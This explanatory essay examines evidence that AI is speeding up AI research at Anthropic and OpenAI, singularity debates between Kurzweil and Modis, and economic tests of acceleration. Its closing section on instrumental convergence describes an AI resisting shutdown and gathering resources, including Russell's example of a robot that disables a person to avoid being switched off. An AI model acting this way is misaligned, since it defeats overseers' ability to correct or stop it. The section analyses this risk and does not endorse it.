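METR reached this figure partly by ruling out other causes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered whether Anthropic's Mythos was simply a much larger model, since it cost about five times as much to use. METR is confident that a faster rise in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

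Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. That was double what staff had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster to the same degree.

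There are other reasons to doubt such answers. In a METR survey from May 2026, respondents typically said that AI tripled their speed but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, 130 staff reported a median fourfold gain in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as well off without AI if every technical employee could instead fit four hours of work, including meetings, into each hour. Redwood thought this very unlikely.

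A simple formula makes it possible to compare the staff's answers with the index. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes it from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood:

speed of software progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

*L* is research labour, done by people or AI, and *C* is the compute available for research. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed, while doubling labour alone raises it by only about 50%.

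| Research labour rises | Software progress speeds up, with the same compute |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 3.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 4 times | 2.1 times |
| 12 times | 3.9 times |

If staff were 12 times as productive, progress should have sped up nearly fourfold, more than METR's high figure of 3. A productivity gain of about 3.5 times would fit a doubling in the pace of progress much better. A METR note in July 2026 had given the same figure as a guess, and said Anthropic might reach it "in the next year or so". METR's estimate of a doubling came four months later.

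### The growth in research compute

The table assumes that compute stayed the same, but it changed. Tadepalli's objection concerns the compute a company uses to test research ideas, not the compute it uses to produce its models. If AI helps researchers come up with more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. Taking this into account, Tadepalli estimates that AI is responsible for less than half of the acceleration.

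Suppose that AI doubles the research labour and Anthropic also doubles its research compute, so that progress becomes twice as fast. The extra compute alone would make progress about 1.4 times as fast, and the AI alone about 1.5 times. There is no uniquely correct way to divide the credit for the doubling, but dividing it by the exponents gives AI 55%. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%, which is in line with Tadepalli's estimate.

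This matters for an intelligence explosion because if half of the speed-up needs research compute to rise in step with AI labour, that half will last only as long as Anthropic can find the money and the chips. METR saw no evidence that shortages of compute or data, or limits on improving algorithms, would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in its conclusion.

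### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which a reader would need to settle the argument about compute. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

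Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and give other developers a road map. Both reasons are believable, and the second would also be a good reason to redact them if the speed-up were dangerous.

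METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR reached a conclusion.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the central estimate in the private version of the same document was just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version understated the acceleration. A company preparing to sell shares might want to exaggerate its speed, but Anthropic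 also had a reason to stay below 2, because faster progress brings it closer to a warning threshold in its own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

### The laboratories' own counts

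Anthropic and OpenAI have also tried to measure how much research their models do. Anthropic published its figure in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, and OpenAI did so in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026).

| Laboratory | What it counted | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development work that Claude led | Under 1% in February | 26% in August |
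| OpenAI | Share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed unaided | 23% in March | 46% in October |

Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings by its own models, which would inflate the result if they overrated the contribution of models like themselves. People also still supervised the work that Claude "led". Naam notes that in Anthropic's chart, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none autonomously.

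AI's share of the work can also rise without people handing any of their work to it. If a team leads 74 projects itself and then uses AI to lead 26 small extra ones it would otherwise have skipped, AI leads 26% of the projects, but people still lead all the ones they led before. Something like this probably explains part of Anthropic's increase, though it would be surprising if it explained all of a six-month rise from under 1%.

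OpenAI counted tasks that its researchers had handed to agents, grouped them by how long a person would need, and estimated how many the agents finished without help. The researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so if they avoided ones that agents were bound to fail, the 46% completion rate is too high for research as a whole. But as agents improve, researchers are likely to give them harder work of the same length, so the increase from 23% to 46% would understate the agents' improvement.

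Naam finds the earlier OpenAI data discouraging. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded unaided only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they reached 80% success only on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. On METR's coding tests, Claude Mythos Preview reached 80% on three-hour tasks, which are twelve times as long. Naam admits that this compares different models on different tasks, but thinks the gap is too large for that to fully explain it. Real research tasks are probably less tidy than test tasks.

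An agent that succeeds at each task 46% of the time would complete a project of ten such tasks only about once in 2,400 attempts. Checking and retrying greatly improve the odds. If the agent had a perfect test for correct answers and its attempts were independent, five attempts would raise its success rate on one task from 46% to 95%. But agents often repeat the same mistake, and much research has no perfect test.

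### Attempts at whole research projects

Sayash Kapoor, the sceptic who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, co-led a more direct trial in 2026, called shadow evaluations. AI agents attempted the research questions of two unpublished papers, so they could not find the answers online. The papers' authors judged the results and rejected them.

This is closer to an AI researcher's work than a two-hour task is, because the judges assessed whether the research as a whole was good enough. But two papers is a very small sample, and authors who have spent months on a question may favour their own approach. Even so, the result is consistent with what METR heard at Anthropic, which was that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers did describe "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

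Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that adding agents and compute to a laboratory increases friction and repetition, citing Paul Allen's complexity brake. In the growth model, this friction would mean a lower λ, but the loop could still speed up.

### How strong would the loop have to be?

Naam expects AI to improve very rapidly and eventually to carry out research by itself, but he doubts that its self-improvement will run away. He estimates from the best current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

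The simplest way to understand this is to suppose that each unit of progress enables AI to add *g* further units, each of which enables another *g*, and so on. The total is

1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *g*)

if *g* is below 1. If *g* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. A loop that needs to be 5 to 10 times stronger has a *g* between 0.1 and 0.2, which gives a total between 1.11 and 1.25. AI would then add 11% to 25% to the progress that people make, and the process would stop if they did.

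METR's figures imply a stronger loop. If AI supplies 0.8 of a total pace of 2, it is responsible for 40% of current progress, so *g* is 0.4 and the loop would need to be only 2.5 times stronger for *g* to reach 1. With Tadepalli's lower share, AI supplies less than 0.5 of the 2, so *g* is below 0.25 and the loop would need to be more than 4 times stronger. That is close to Naam's range, which suggests that the disagreement over research compute could account for much of the difference. The comparison is rough because it treats AI's average share of progress as the effect of the next improvement.

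*g* is also unlikely to stay the same. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. If the strength of the loop doubled that quickly, it would rise fivefold in about 16 months and tenfold in less than two years. But a success rate of 46% can double only once more, so future gains would have to come from longer or more important tasks. Naam says he could be wrong, forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and the field needs better data.

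### Weak and strong recursion

People also disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. Some writers use the term for any feedback from AI to better AI, and others only for feedback above a certain strength, according to a METR note from July 2026. Dean Ball proposes a different distinction in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. In *weak recursion*, a technology is an important input to better versions of itself. For example, metalworkers used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. In *strong recursion*, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor autonomously. As far as anyone knows, this has never happened.

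Ball finds plenty of evidence for weak recursion in the METR study and almost none for strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects people did most of the specifying. Ball adds that the AI doing the work runs on its own compute, which companies have increased enormously since METR's baseline period.

Ball's essay argues against banning the use of AI to improve AI. Ball works at OpenAI, which would lose a great deal from such a ban, though the essay gives only personal views. The argument therefore deserves careful checking, and most of it holds up. Weak recursion has been normal for thousands of years without causing an explosion, so feedback alone is not evidence of a runaway.

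But iron tools did not do the metalworkers' thinking, so the comparison becomes less useful as AI does more of the thinking. There may also be no clear moment when weak recursion becomes strong. A team in which people choose the goals and AI does everything else would still count as weak recursion, yet it could be very fast, depending on how long people take to choose. Ball accepts that weak recursion could bring faster progress over the next year than anyone has seen.

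### Does AI research resemble mathematics?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to expect superintelligence to take at least most of another decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he had changed his mind, largely because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics. He argues that AI is likely to make similarly rapid progress in AI research because the two fields are alike.

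Work in both fields happens almost entirely on computers or on paper, and an AI can make many attempts and keep the ones that work. This probably helped AI in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof quickly and for certain. Naam, who doesn't expect a runaway, predicts superhuman AI in fields where machines can check their own answers, including parts of computer science and coding.

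Checking an idea is often much harder in AI research than in mathematics. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers have to train a model with it, which uses scarce compute. The result may differ between small and large models, whereas a proof stays valid regardless of computing power. A higher test score also may not mean a more useful model. Anthropic's index mainly covers tasks that are easy to check, so it provides less evidence about the parts of AI research that differ most from mathematics.

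OpenAI's results by type of work are a partial test of Patel's comparison. In October, its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If only ease of checking mattered, these results would probably be reversed, because a computer can test code, while monitoring a training run seems to require judgement. The code tasks may simply have been harder, or OpenAI's systems may be too large and tangled for an agent to understand. Whatever the reason, progress in mathematics is a poor guide to which parts of AI research will be automated first. It does show that AI successes in a field can go from occasional to very frequent within a year, which makes Patel's shorter forecast more reasonable than it would have seemed in 2025.

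### Forecasts from the same evidence

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Until then, even its author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date earlier, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026). Ege Erdil, whose estimates of *r* were above 1 for one of chess and computer vision and below 1 for the other, gave a slower forecast in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

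| Forecaster | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best AI researchers is likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown; 35–65% chance that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI in about 2028, instead of 2031 |
| Patel | AI matches the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 |
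| Erdil | About a 20% chance before 2029 of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert; full automation by 2040 as a median |

The forecasts are closer than the dates 2027 and 2040 suggest, because those dates refer to different events. The AI Futures Project puts the probability of AI outdoing human experts at roughly two to three times Erdil's estimate, with a deadline one year earlier. That is still a large disagreement, but Erdil takes an early intelligence explosion seriously, and not everyone at the project who wrote the forecasts thinks one is more likely than not.

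The shorter forecasts are not independent evidence. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. Mowshowitz reports that METR's study led many people to expect faster progress, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A doubling is a big surprise by comparison. But if Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, AI alone raised the pace to less than 1.5 times its old level, which is much less surprising.

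The main dispute is therefore about what happens to progress when research compute grows more slowly. If Anthropic's progress kept its new pace through a year of flat research compute, growth in compute would be a hard explanation to defend, and Erdil's median would look too late. If the pace fell back towards the old one, the AI Futures Project would have mistaken the effects of a spending boom for a feedback loop. Larger shadow evaluations could test the other disputed point, which is whether agents that finish half of their afternoon-long tasks are close to finishing a research project that its own authors would accept.

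## Modis and Moore on whether growth runs away or levels off

METR measured about a year of faster progress at one company, which is too short a record to show whether the pace will keep rising. Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Modis studied that question over the history of life and technology, using largely the same data. Kurzweil concluded that a singularity is near, while Modis concluded that it cannot happen because all growth in nature eventually levels off. Modis thinks the pace of change is already at its peak.

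### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, described evolution as a process of positive feedback. Each stage produces more capable methods, which help to create the next stage, so the next stage goes faster. He applies this to technology as well as to living things. In the talk *The Singularity*, he said that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, and that the 21st century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of around 2000. One gets about that figure by counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end:

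10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

Kurzweil's best-known evidence is a chart in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Each point is a milestone, such as the first cities or the printing press. The horizontal axis shows how long ago it happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line. In Modis's version of the data, the gap shrinks from 1.9 billion years between the origin of life and the first complex cells to 45 years between the transistor and the internet.

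### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

Three simple equations describe growth that starts slowly and then seems to take off. In each, *x* is the amount so far, *x*₀ is the starting amount, *k* is a constant and *M* is a ceiling.

| Growth | Rate of growth | Amount at time *t* | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | *kx* | *x*₀e^(*kt*) | Rises forever, but is finite at every date |
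| Logistic | *kx*(1 − *x*/*M*) | *M* / (1 + (*M*/*x*₀ − 1)e^(−*kt*)) | Levels off at *M* |
| Hyperbolic | *kx*² | *x*₀ / (1 − *kx*₀*t*) | Infinite when *t* = 1/(*kx*₀) |

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula breaks down, for example by giving an infinite answer. Only hyperbolic growth has one. As in Chalmers's speed explosion, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into a finite time. (The model of AI research in the discussion of Paul Allen behaves like this when *r* is above 1.)

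Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* illustrates exponential growth with a bank account that earns 1% a year. The balance doubles about every 70 years whether it starts at a hundred dollars or a million, and no year is special. Kurzweil often claims faster, "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Even that stays finite at every date, so his law doesn't produce a singularity in the mathematical sense.

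Early data cannot distinguish an exponential from a logistic curve. Suppose that something starts at 1 and doubles every period, at least at first:

| Periods | Exponential | Logistic with a ceiling of 1,000 | Logistic with a ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |

After five periods, a small measurement error would hide the difference between 32 and 31. After ten, the lower ceiling is obvious, but someone on the curve with the higher ceiling still could not tell that growth would level off.

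### Modis on the "knee"

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that every real-world exponential is the early part of a logistic curve. Rabbits in a fenced field, for example, multiply quickly until they run short of grass. He also objects to Kurzweil's talk of a "knee", the point where an exponential suddenly seems to shoot upwards. An exponential has no such point. It is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and on an ordinary scale the apparent bend moves with the scale of the vertical axis.

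Modis then estimates how much growth could remain. When a logistic curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% higher, and he thinks most people would notice the gap. A process that still looks exponential is therefore below about 13% of its ceiling. He also argues that a process below roughly 10% cannot yet affect society very seriously, and compares it to a seedling that rabbits may still eat. His examples put the knee of the curve between 7% and 13% of the ceiling, so the process can grow to only seven to fourteen times its size at that point.

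The first half of this is sound, but the second assumes what Modis needs to prove. Something can transform society at a millionth of its eventual size, and nobody knows the ceiling for computing or intelligence in advance. His 2012 forecasts show how easy it is to set a ceiling too low:

| Trend | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a processor | At most about eight times the 2012 number by the late 2020s | By 2023 Apple was selling a laptop processor with 92 billion, about thirty times as many as Intel's largest in 2012 |
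| Internet use outside the United States and European Union | A ceiling of 33% of people within ten years | About two-thirds of the whole world was online by 2022 |
| US economic output | Slower and slower growth from 2013 | Growth has averaged more than 2% a year, with no steady decline |

Modis has had successes too. He fitted a curve to US AIDS deaths up to 1988, when some forecasters expected a catastrophe, and correctly predicted that AIDS deaths would level off at just over 2% of all deaths in the 1990s.

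Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but says that a new one takes over when the old one slows down. One of Modis's own examples supports this. He used US oil production as a model case of a logistic curve nearing its ceiling, but then fracking spread, and in 2023 the United States produced more crude oil than any country ever had. Modis replies that a series of S-curves lies within a larger S-curve, which also has a ceiling. That is probably true, and Kurzweil agrees that growth will eventually level off, but he expects this to happen after the singularity. They disagree about how high the ceiling is, which the early part of the curve doesn't show.

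Modis also thinks that society restrains runaway trends without anyone planning it. From the 1920s, car accidents killed about 24 of every 100,000 Americans each year for some sixty years, although the number of cars kept growing. That kind of adjustment depends on people seeing the harm and reacting over years, and an intelligence explosion inside a company might happen too fast for that.

### Twenty-eight milestones

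Modis collected the data behind Kurzweil's chart for a paper published in 2002. He gathered 302 milestones from timelines by scientists and reference works, and grouped them into 28 clusters, from the Big Bang to the internet. To turn dates into amounts of change, he assumed that all 28 were equally important and defined importance as

importance = change introduced × time until the next milestone

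A milestone that came 25 years before the next one therefore counts as twice as much change as one that came 50 years before the next. Modis fitted two curves to the results and used each to predict the dates of the next five milestones.

| Milestone | Logistic fit | Exponential fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

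In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024, first appeared in 2022), Modis compared these dates with what had happened. If growth were exponential, five milestones should have arrived in twenty years, and he had seen none. There had been many smaller advances, but nothing comparable to the internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

The comparison is less damaging to Kurzweil than it looks. Modis's curve is exponential in the number of milestones, not in calendar time. On that fit, each gap between milestones is 0.47 times as long as the one before: 6.5 years, then 3.1, then 1.5. The gaps add up to about twelve years, so infinitely many milestones should have occurred by around 2022. In calendar time, this is hyperbolic growth with a true singularity, more than twenty years before Kurzweil's date of 2045. Modis wrote in 2012 that the uncertainty in his date "could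 easily be more than 20 years". With an error that large, none of the five milestones need be overdue. Their absence is evidence against this particular fit but has almost no bearing on Good's argument.

### Who chooses the milestones?

Kurzweil defends the chart by saying that the same pattern appears in fifteen lists, which different people drew up for different purposes, so it doesn't depend on one person's taste. But Modis says only twelve of his own timelines were independent. One was his guesswork, he added the dates to another, and a third came from a biology professor's class assignment.

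Agreement among the lists also doesn't remove a bias that all their compilers share. People remember recent events better than distant ones, so any list of milestones may be too crowded near the present. Modis raised this objection himself, after someone told him to add Facebook because it was as important as the internet. He later answered that people don't forget the most important events, and that the milestones since the Renaissance largely determine his forecasts. That answer is reasonable for events such as the industrial revolution, but less convincing for deciding which of last year's inventions will matter in 500 years.

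His method of grouping milestones adds to the problem because it uses wider time bins for the more distant past. Even milestones scattered without any pattern could then form clusters with long gaps in the distant past and short gaps near the present.

Since 2022, Modis has changed his mind about whether a new milestone has arrived. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as a milestone dated 2023, ten years before his logistic forecast and fourteen years after his exponential one. So both curves missed, the logistic by less. (The 2025 study restarts the count at the domestication of fire and uses a fresh set of 128 milestones, including a list supplied by ChatGPT.)

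The gaps between the latest milestones are still getting shorter. Modern physics and nuclear energy are 55 years apart, nuclear energy and the internet are 44, and the internet and AI are 28. Modis nevertheless finds that change is now at its maximum and expects the next milestone in about 2050. His earlier study put the maximum in the 1990s, so the peak moved when he added a new milestone. Such a shift would be expected if the data came from too early on the curve to show the ceiling.

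Modis's measure is also odd in that AI's early arrival increases the amount of change credited to the internet. It is also unclear what would count as the next milestone. If AI proves the Riemann hypothesis and then designs a better AI, someone compiling the list could add two more milestones or treat both as part of "AI, 2023".

Modis also offers a theoretical reason to expect a decline. Cream floating on coffee is easy to describe, and so is a completely mixed cup, but the swirls in between are complicated. He argues that complexity in the universe must likewise rise and then fall as disorder increases. Even if he is right, the argument doesn't show when complexity will peak. Unlike a closed cup of coffee, the Earth receives energy from the sun, and will for billions of years.

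### Moore's doubts and Moore's law

Future Timeline (2023) found Gordon Moore's scepticism somewhat ironic, since his law had "practically" created the online community of singularity believers, as one of its members put it. In 2008 Moore offered an argument against the singularity, though he did not claim that it explained his doubts. He thought evolution had given people much more than intellect, including the ability to manipulate things with their hands, and he did not see how machines would close the whole gap even if they surpassed people intellectually.

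That concession leaves room for an intelligence explosion. Designing and testing software takes almost no manual skill, so machines could improve AI for some time without that skill. It matters more when further improvement needs new chip factories, but people or fairly simple robots could do that work.

Moore's law is a more useful guide to growth than his comment. In 1965 he observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the doubling period to two years. Courtland (2015) wrote in *The Law That's Not a Law* that the prediction had helped to drive the progress it described. Chip companies planned to keep up with it, so the trend depended on their willingness to pay as well as on physics.

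Moore gave his view of such trends in the title of a 2003 talk, *No Exponential is Forever*. According to Modis, he expected the exponential growth in transistor numbers to end around 2015, but the numbers have kept rising, at a slower pace. The slowdown is clearer in other measures, such as supercomputer speed. Nordhaus (2017) noted in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that the speed of the fastest supercomputer grew by 82% a year between 2007 and 2016. At that rate, the record would have passed a billion billion calculations per second in 2020. It did so in 2022, and rose by only about two-thirds over the next three years.

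AI companies have obtained far more computing power by buying more chips, so growth in compute could level off for lack of money or electricity long before engineers reach the smallest possible transistor. If better AI software could make up for a shortage of chips, an intelligence explosion could continue after Moore's law ended.

### Hofstadter changes his mind

Douglas Hofstadter thought for decades that AI would level off below human ability. According to Quartz's *Q&A*, he pictured the machines' curve approaching the human line from below and never crossing it. Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008) quotes him as saying that Kurzweil was terrified of dying and that this clouded his objectivity. According to *Hofstadter on AI*, he was glad that AI still had a very long way to go, and told the same interviewer that Kurzweil's vision was really a pessimistic view of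 the human mind.

Douglas Hofstadter's first serious doubt came from chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he had guessed that no program would beat every human at chess unless it also had general intelligence. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, and it could do nothing else. Later, a program wrote a mazurka in the style of Chopin, and many of the music faculty at the Eastman School mistook it for real Chopin. By 2014 he was telling Google's engineers that he was "terrified", as Melanie Mitchell recounts in a passage reproduced in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*. He still strongly doubted the premise of the singularity, but wondered whether Kurzweil might be wrong only about the timescale.

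In a June 2023 interview, after GPT-4 came out, Hofstadter said that his core beliefs were collapsing and that machines might very soon be far more intelligent than people. Asked what "soon" meant, he said that part of him thought five years, part thought twenty, and part had no idea. The interview is transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023). He remained critical of the systems, and The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes him as calling it a deep mistake to treat them as reliable authorities on the world.

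Hofstadter revised his timeline after seeing machines do things he had expected to take centuries, but he offered no new argument that they would improve themselves faster and faster. His testimony still deserves some weight because he hates the conclusion, so nobody can dismiss it as wishful thinking, as he had once discounted Kurzweil's forecast.

### Economic growth has already bent once

World output grew roughly hyperbolically for most of history, until around 1960. Scott Alexander points out in his essay *1960* that a Roman, a medieval Burgundian or a Victorian could have extended the trend and predicted infinite output in the early 21st century. During that period, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. As countries grew richer, families had fewer children, and this feedback loop weakened. AI could restore it, because a company with more income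 can pay for more AIs to do research without waiting for children to grow up.

The economist Robert Gordon doubts that any invention will match the great ones of the past. Electric light, running water and the car transformed daily life, but each could do so only once. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he found that US output per hour grew by about 2.8% a year from 1920 to 1970, and by about 1.6% a year from 1970 to 2014. Computers and the internet sped up growth again from the mid-1990s, but only for about ten years.

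Gordon's history is a good reason not to assume that a new technology will speed up growth. It is weaker as a forecast, because the inventions he describes helped people work but did not take over the inventing.

### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won the Nobel prize in 2018, asked what statistics should look like if an economic singularity were approaching. Cheap computing alone would not cause one, he points out, because consumers cannot eat electronic output and production also takes labour, energy and materials. If producers cannot easily replace these inputs with information, the inputs remain bottlenecks, and better computers eventually stop mattering to growth. If they can, they shift towards the input that is improving fastest, and growth accelerates.

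In one simulation, the number of workers stays the same, capital improves by 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is 1.25. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Capital ends up with nearly all the income, but wages also soar because total output is so large that even the workers' small share is worth a lot. Output in this model is still finite at every date, so the "singularity" is growth that keeps accelerating. Nordhaus sets the threshold at growth of 20% a year.

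He compared the model with US data up to about 2015:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Unclear |
| Productivity growth is rising | No |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but it would reach the critical level only in about 2100 |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information technology's share of capital is rising | Yes, but the critical level is more than a century away |
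| Industries outside information technology show hidden productivity gains | No |

The dates come from extending past trends in a straight line, a method poorly suited to predicting an acceleration. In the simulation, too, growth seems normal until fairly late. The tests show the economy was not accelerating in 2015, but they cannot rule out a change in the decades after.

### Productivity and income shares

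Nordhaus found the clearest negative result in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Its growth in the United States peaked in the 1950s and averaged only 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014, although computers were improving far faster.

Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued that official statistics were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus agreed that the statistics understated growth in some products, such as mobile phones. But if businesses were using much better information technology than the figures showed, their output should have grown faster than their recorded inputs could explain. He found no broad rise of this kind up to 2014.

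Income shares fit Nordhaus's model a little better. Capital's share of US income rose by close to half a percentage point a year after 2000. The model predicts such a rise, but higher profits for any other reason would also cause one. Some economists also suspect that much of the increase comes from housing or measurement errors.

### Why national statistics could miss an explosion

National figures like these can show whether a technology is transforming the whole economy, but they are much less informative about AI research, which is a tiny part of it. Suppose AI research makes up 0.1% of national output and becomes ten times as productive over five years. Its output rises from 0.1% to 1% of the original economy, which adds less than 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. Ordinary revisions to the statistics could hide an increase that small.

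Even this small gain might not appear in the national accounts at first. Statisticians mostly value a company's in-house research at what it cost, since nobody buys it directly. If a laboratory spends the same amount and makes ten times as many discoveries, the recorded value of its research hardly changes. The gain shows up later, when other companies use the resulting products, which may take years, as it did with electric motors.

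Nordhaus's model also leaves out the process Good described. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, notes that growth accelerates in the model although the rate of innovation is constant, at 10% a year in the simulation. In an intelligence explosion, AI would raise that rate by doing the research itself, and the explosion could begin while producers elsewhere still found workers hard to replace. Productivity figures would be a better test of what followed. If AI far exceeded the best human experts and companies were free to use it, but output per hour still grew by 2% a year for a decade, either the systems would be less capable than they seemed or the bottlenecks outside research would be very strong.

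## Whether a more intelligent machine would seek power

Pinker and Hawkins also argue that a machine more intelligent than people would have no reason to overpower them. This is an objection only to the danger, though readers often mistake it for part of their case against an intelligence explosion. Someone could expect an explosion and deny the danger, or the reverse.

### Pinker on dominance

Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, complained that stories about robots deposing their masters "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". His argument runs roughly as follows:

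1. Intelligence does not supply its own goals, so a system can be clever without wanting anything in particular.
2. People are both clever and inclined to dominate because natural selection, a competitive process, gave them both traits.
3. Engineers do not make machines compete for food and mates, so intelligent machines need not have that inclination.

Few of his opponents would dispute step 1. Researchers who worry about AI call it the orthogonality thesis, and Pinker traces it to the philosopher David Hume.

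Step 3 is less secure, because engineers do not choose each tendency of a modern AI system. In Mounk's interview, the writer Robert Wright says that training a language model resembles evolution as much as learning. Training keeps whatever changes improve the score, including some that nobody planned. But it does not normally reward a network for surviving or leaving descendants, so it seems more likely to produce stubbornness about finishing a task than ambition.

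A person could also seek power by using a machine that has no ambition of its own. Pinker thought an evil genius with a robot army would probably fail, because the plan would require a team of skilled, loyal and secretive conspirators. That was a good point in 2015, but it becomes weaker as AI agents learn to do the work of such a team.

### Hawkins on maps and motives

In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins similarly argues that a machine modeled only on the neocortex would have no urge to escape or rule unless its designers added one. He thinks the neocortex learns a model of the world, while older parts of the brain supply the motives. He compares the model to a map, which can show how to get somewhere but does not determine the destination.

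A machine with only a map would do nothing, so Hawkins accepts that designers will have to give it goals. He thinks a machine with a badly chosen goal would threaten humanity only if it ignored later instructions and seized enough resources to defeat every attempt to stop it. He finds both improbable. His opponents argue that a capable machine could have reason to do both, whatever its goal.

### Instrumental convergence

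The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described this problem in 2008, and Nick Bostrom later named it instrumental convergence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has made the best-known case for it against Pinker. The argument has five steps:

1. A system has a goal and makes plans to reach it.
2. For almost any goal, the system is less likely to succeed if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal.
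3. It is more likely to succeed if it has more money, computing power and skill.
4. So a system that plans well enough will tend to protect itself, protect its goal and gather resources, unless its goal or design gives it a reason not to.
5. People may want the same resources, or want to switch the system off, so its plans can conflict with theirs.

Clark points out in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley* that none of this requires consciousness or a desire for domination, so Pinker's evolutionary argument does not rebut it.

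In a 2019 exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell gave the example of a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the coffee is worth 1 point and the chance of a switch-off is 1%, the robot earns 0.99 points on average by leaving the person alone and 1 point by pressing the button, so its best plan is to press it.

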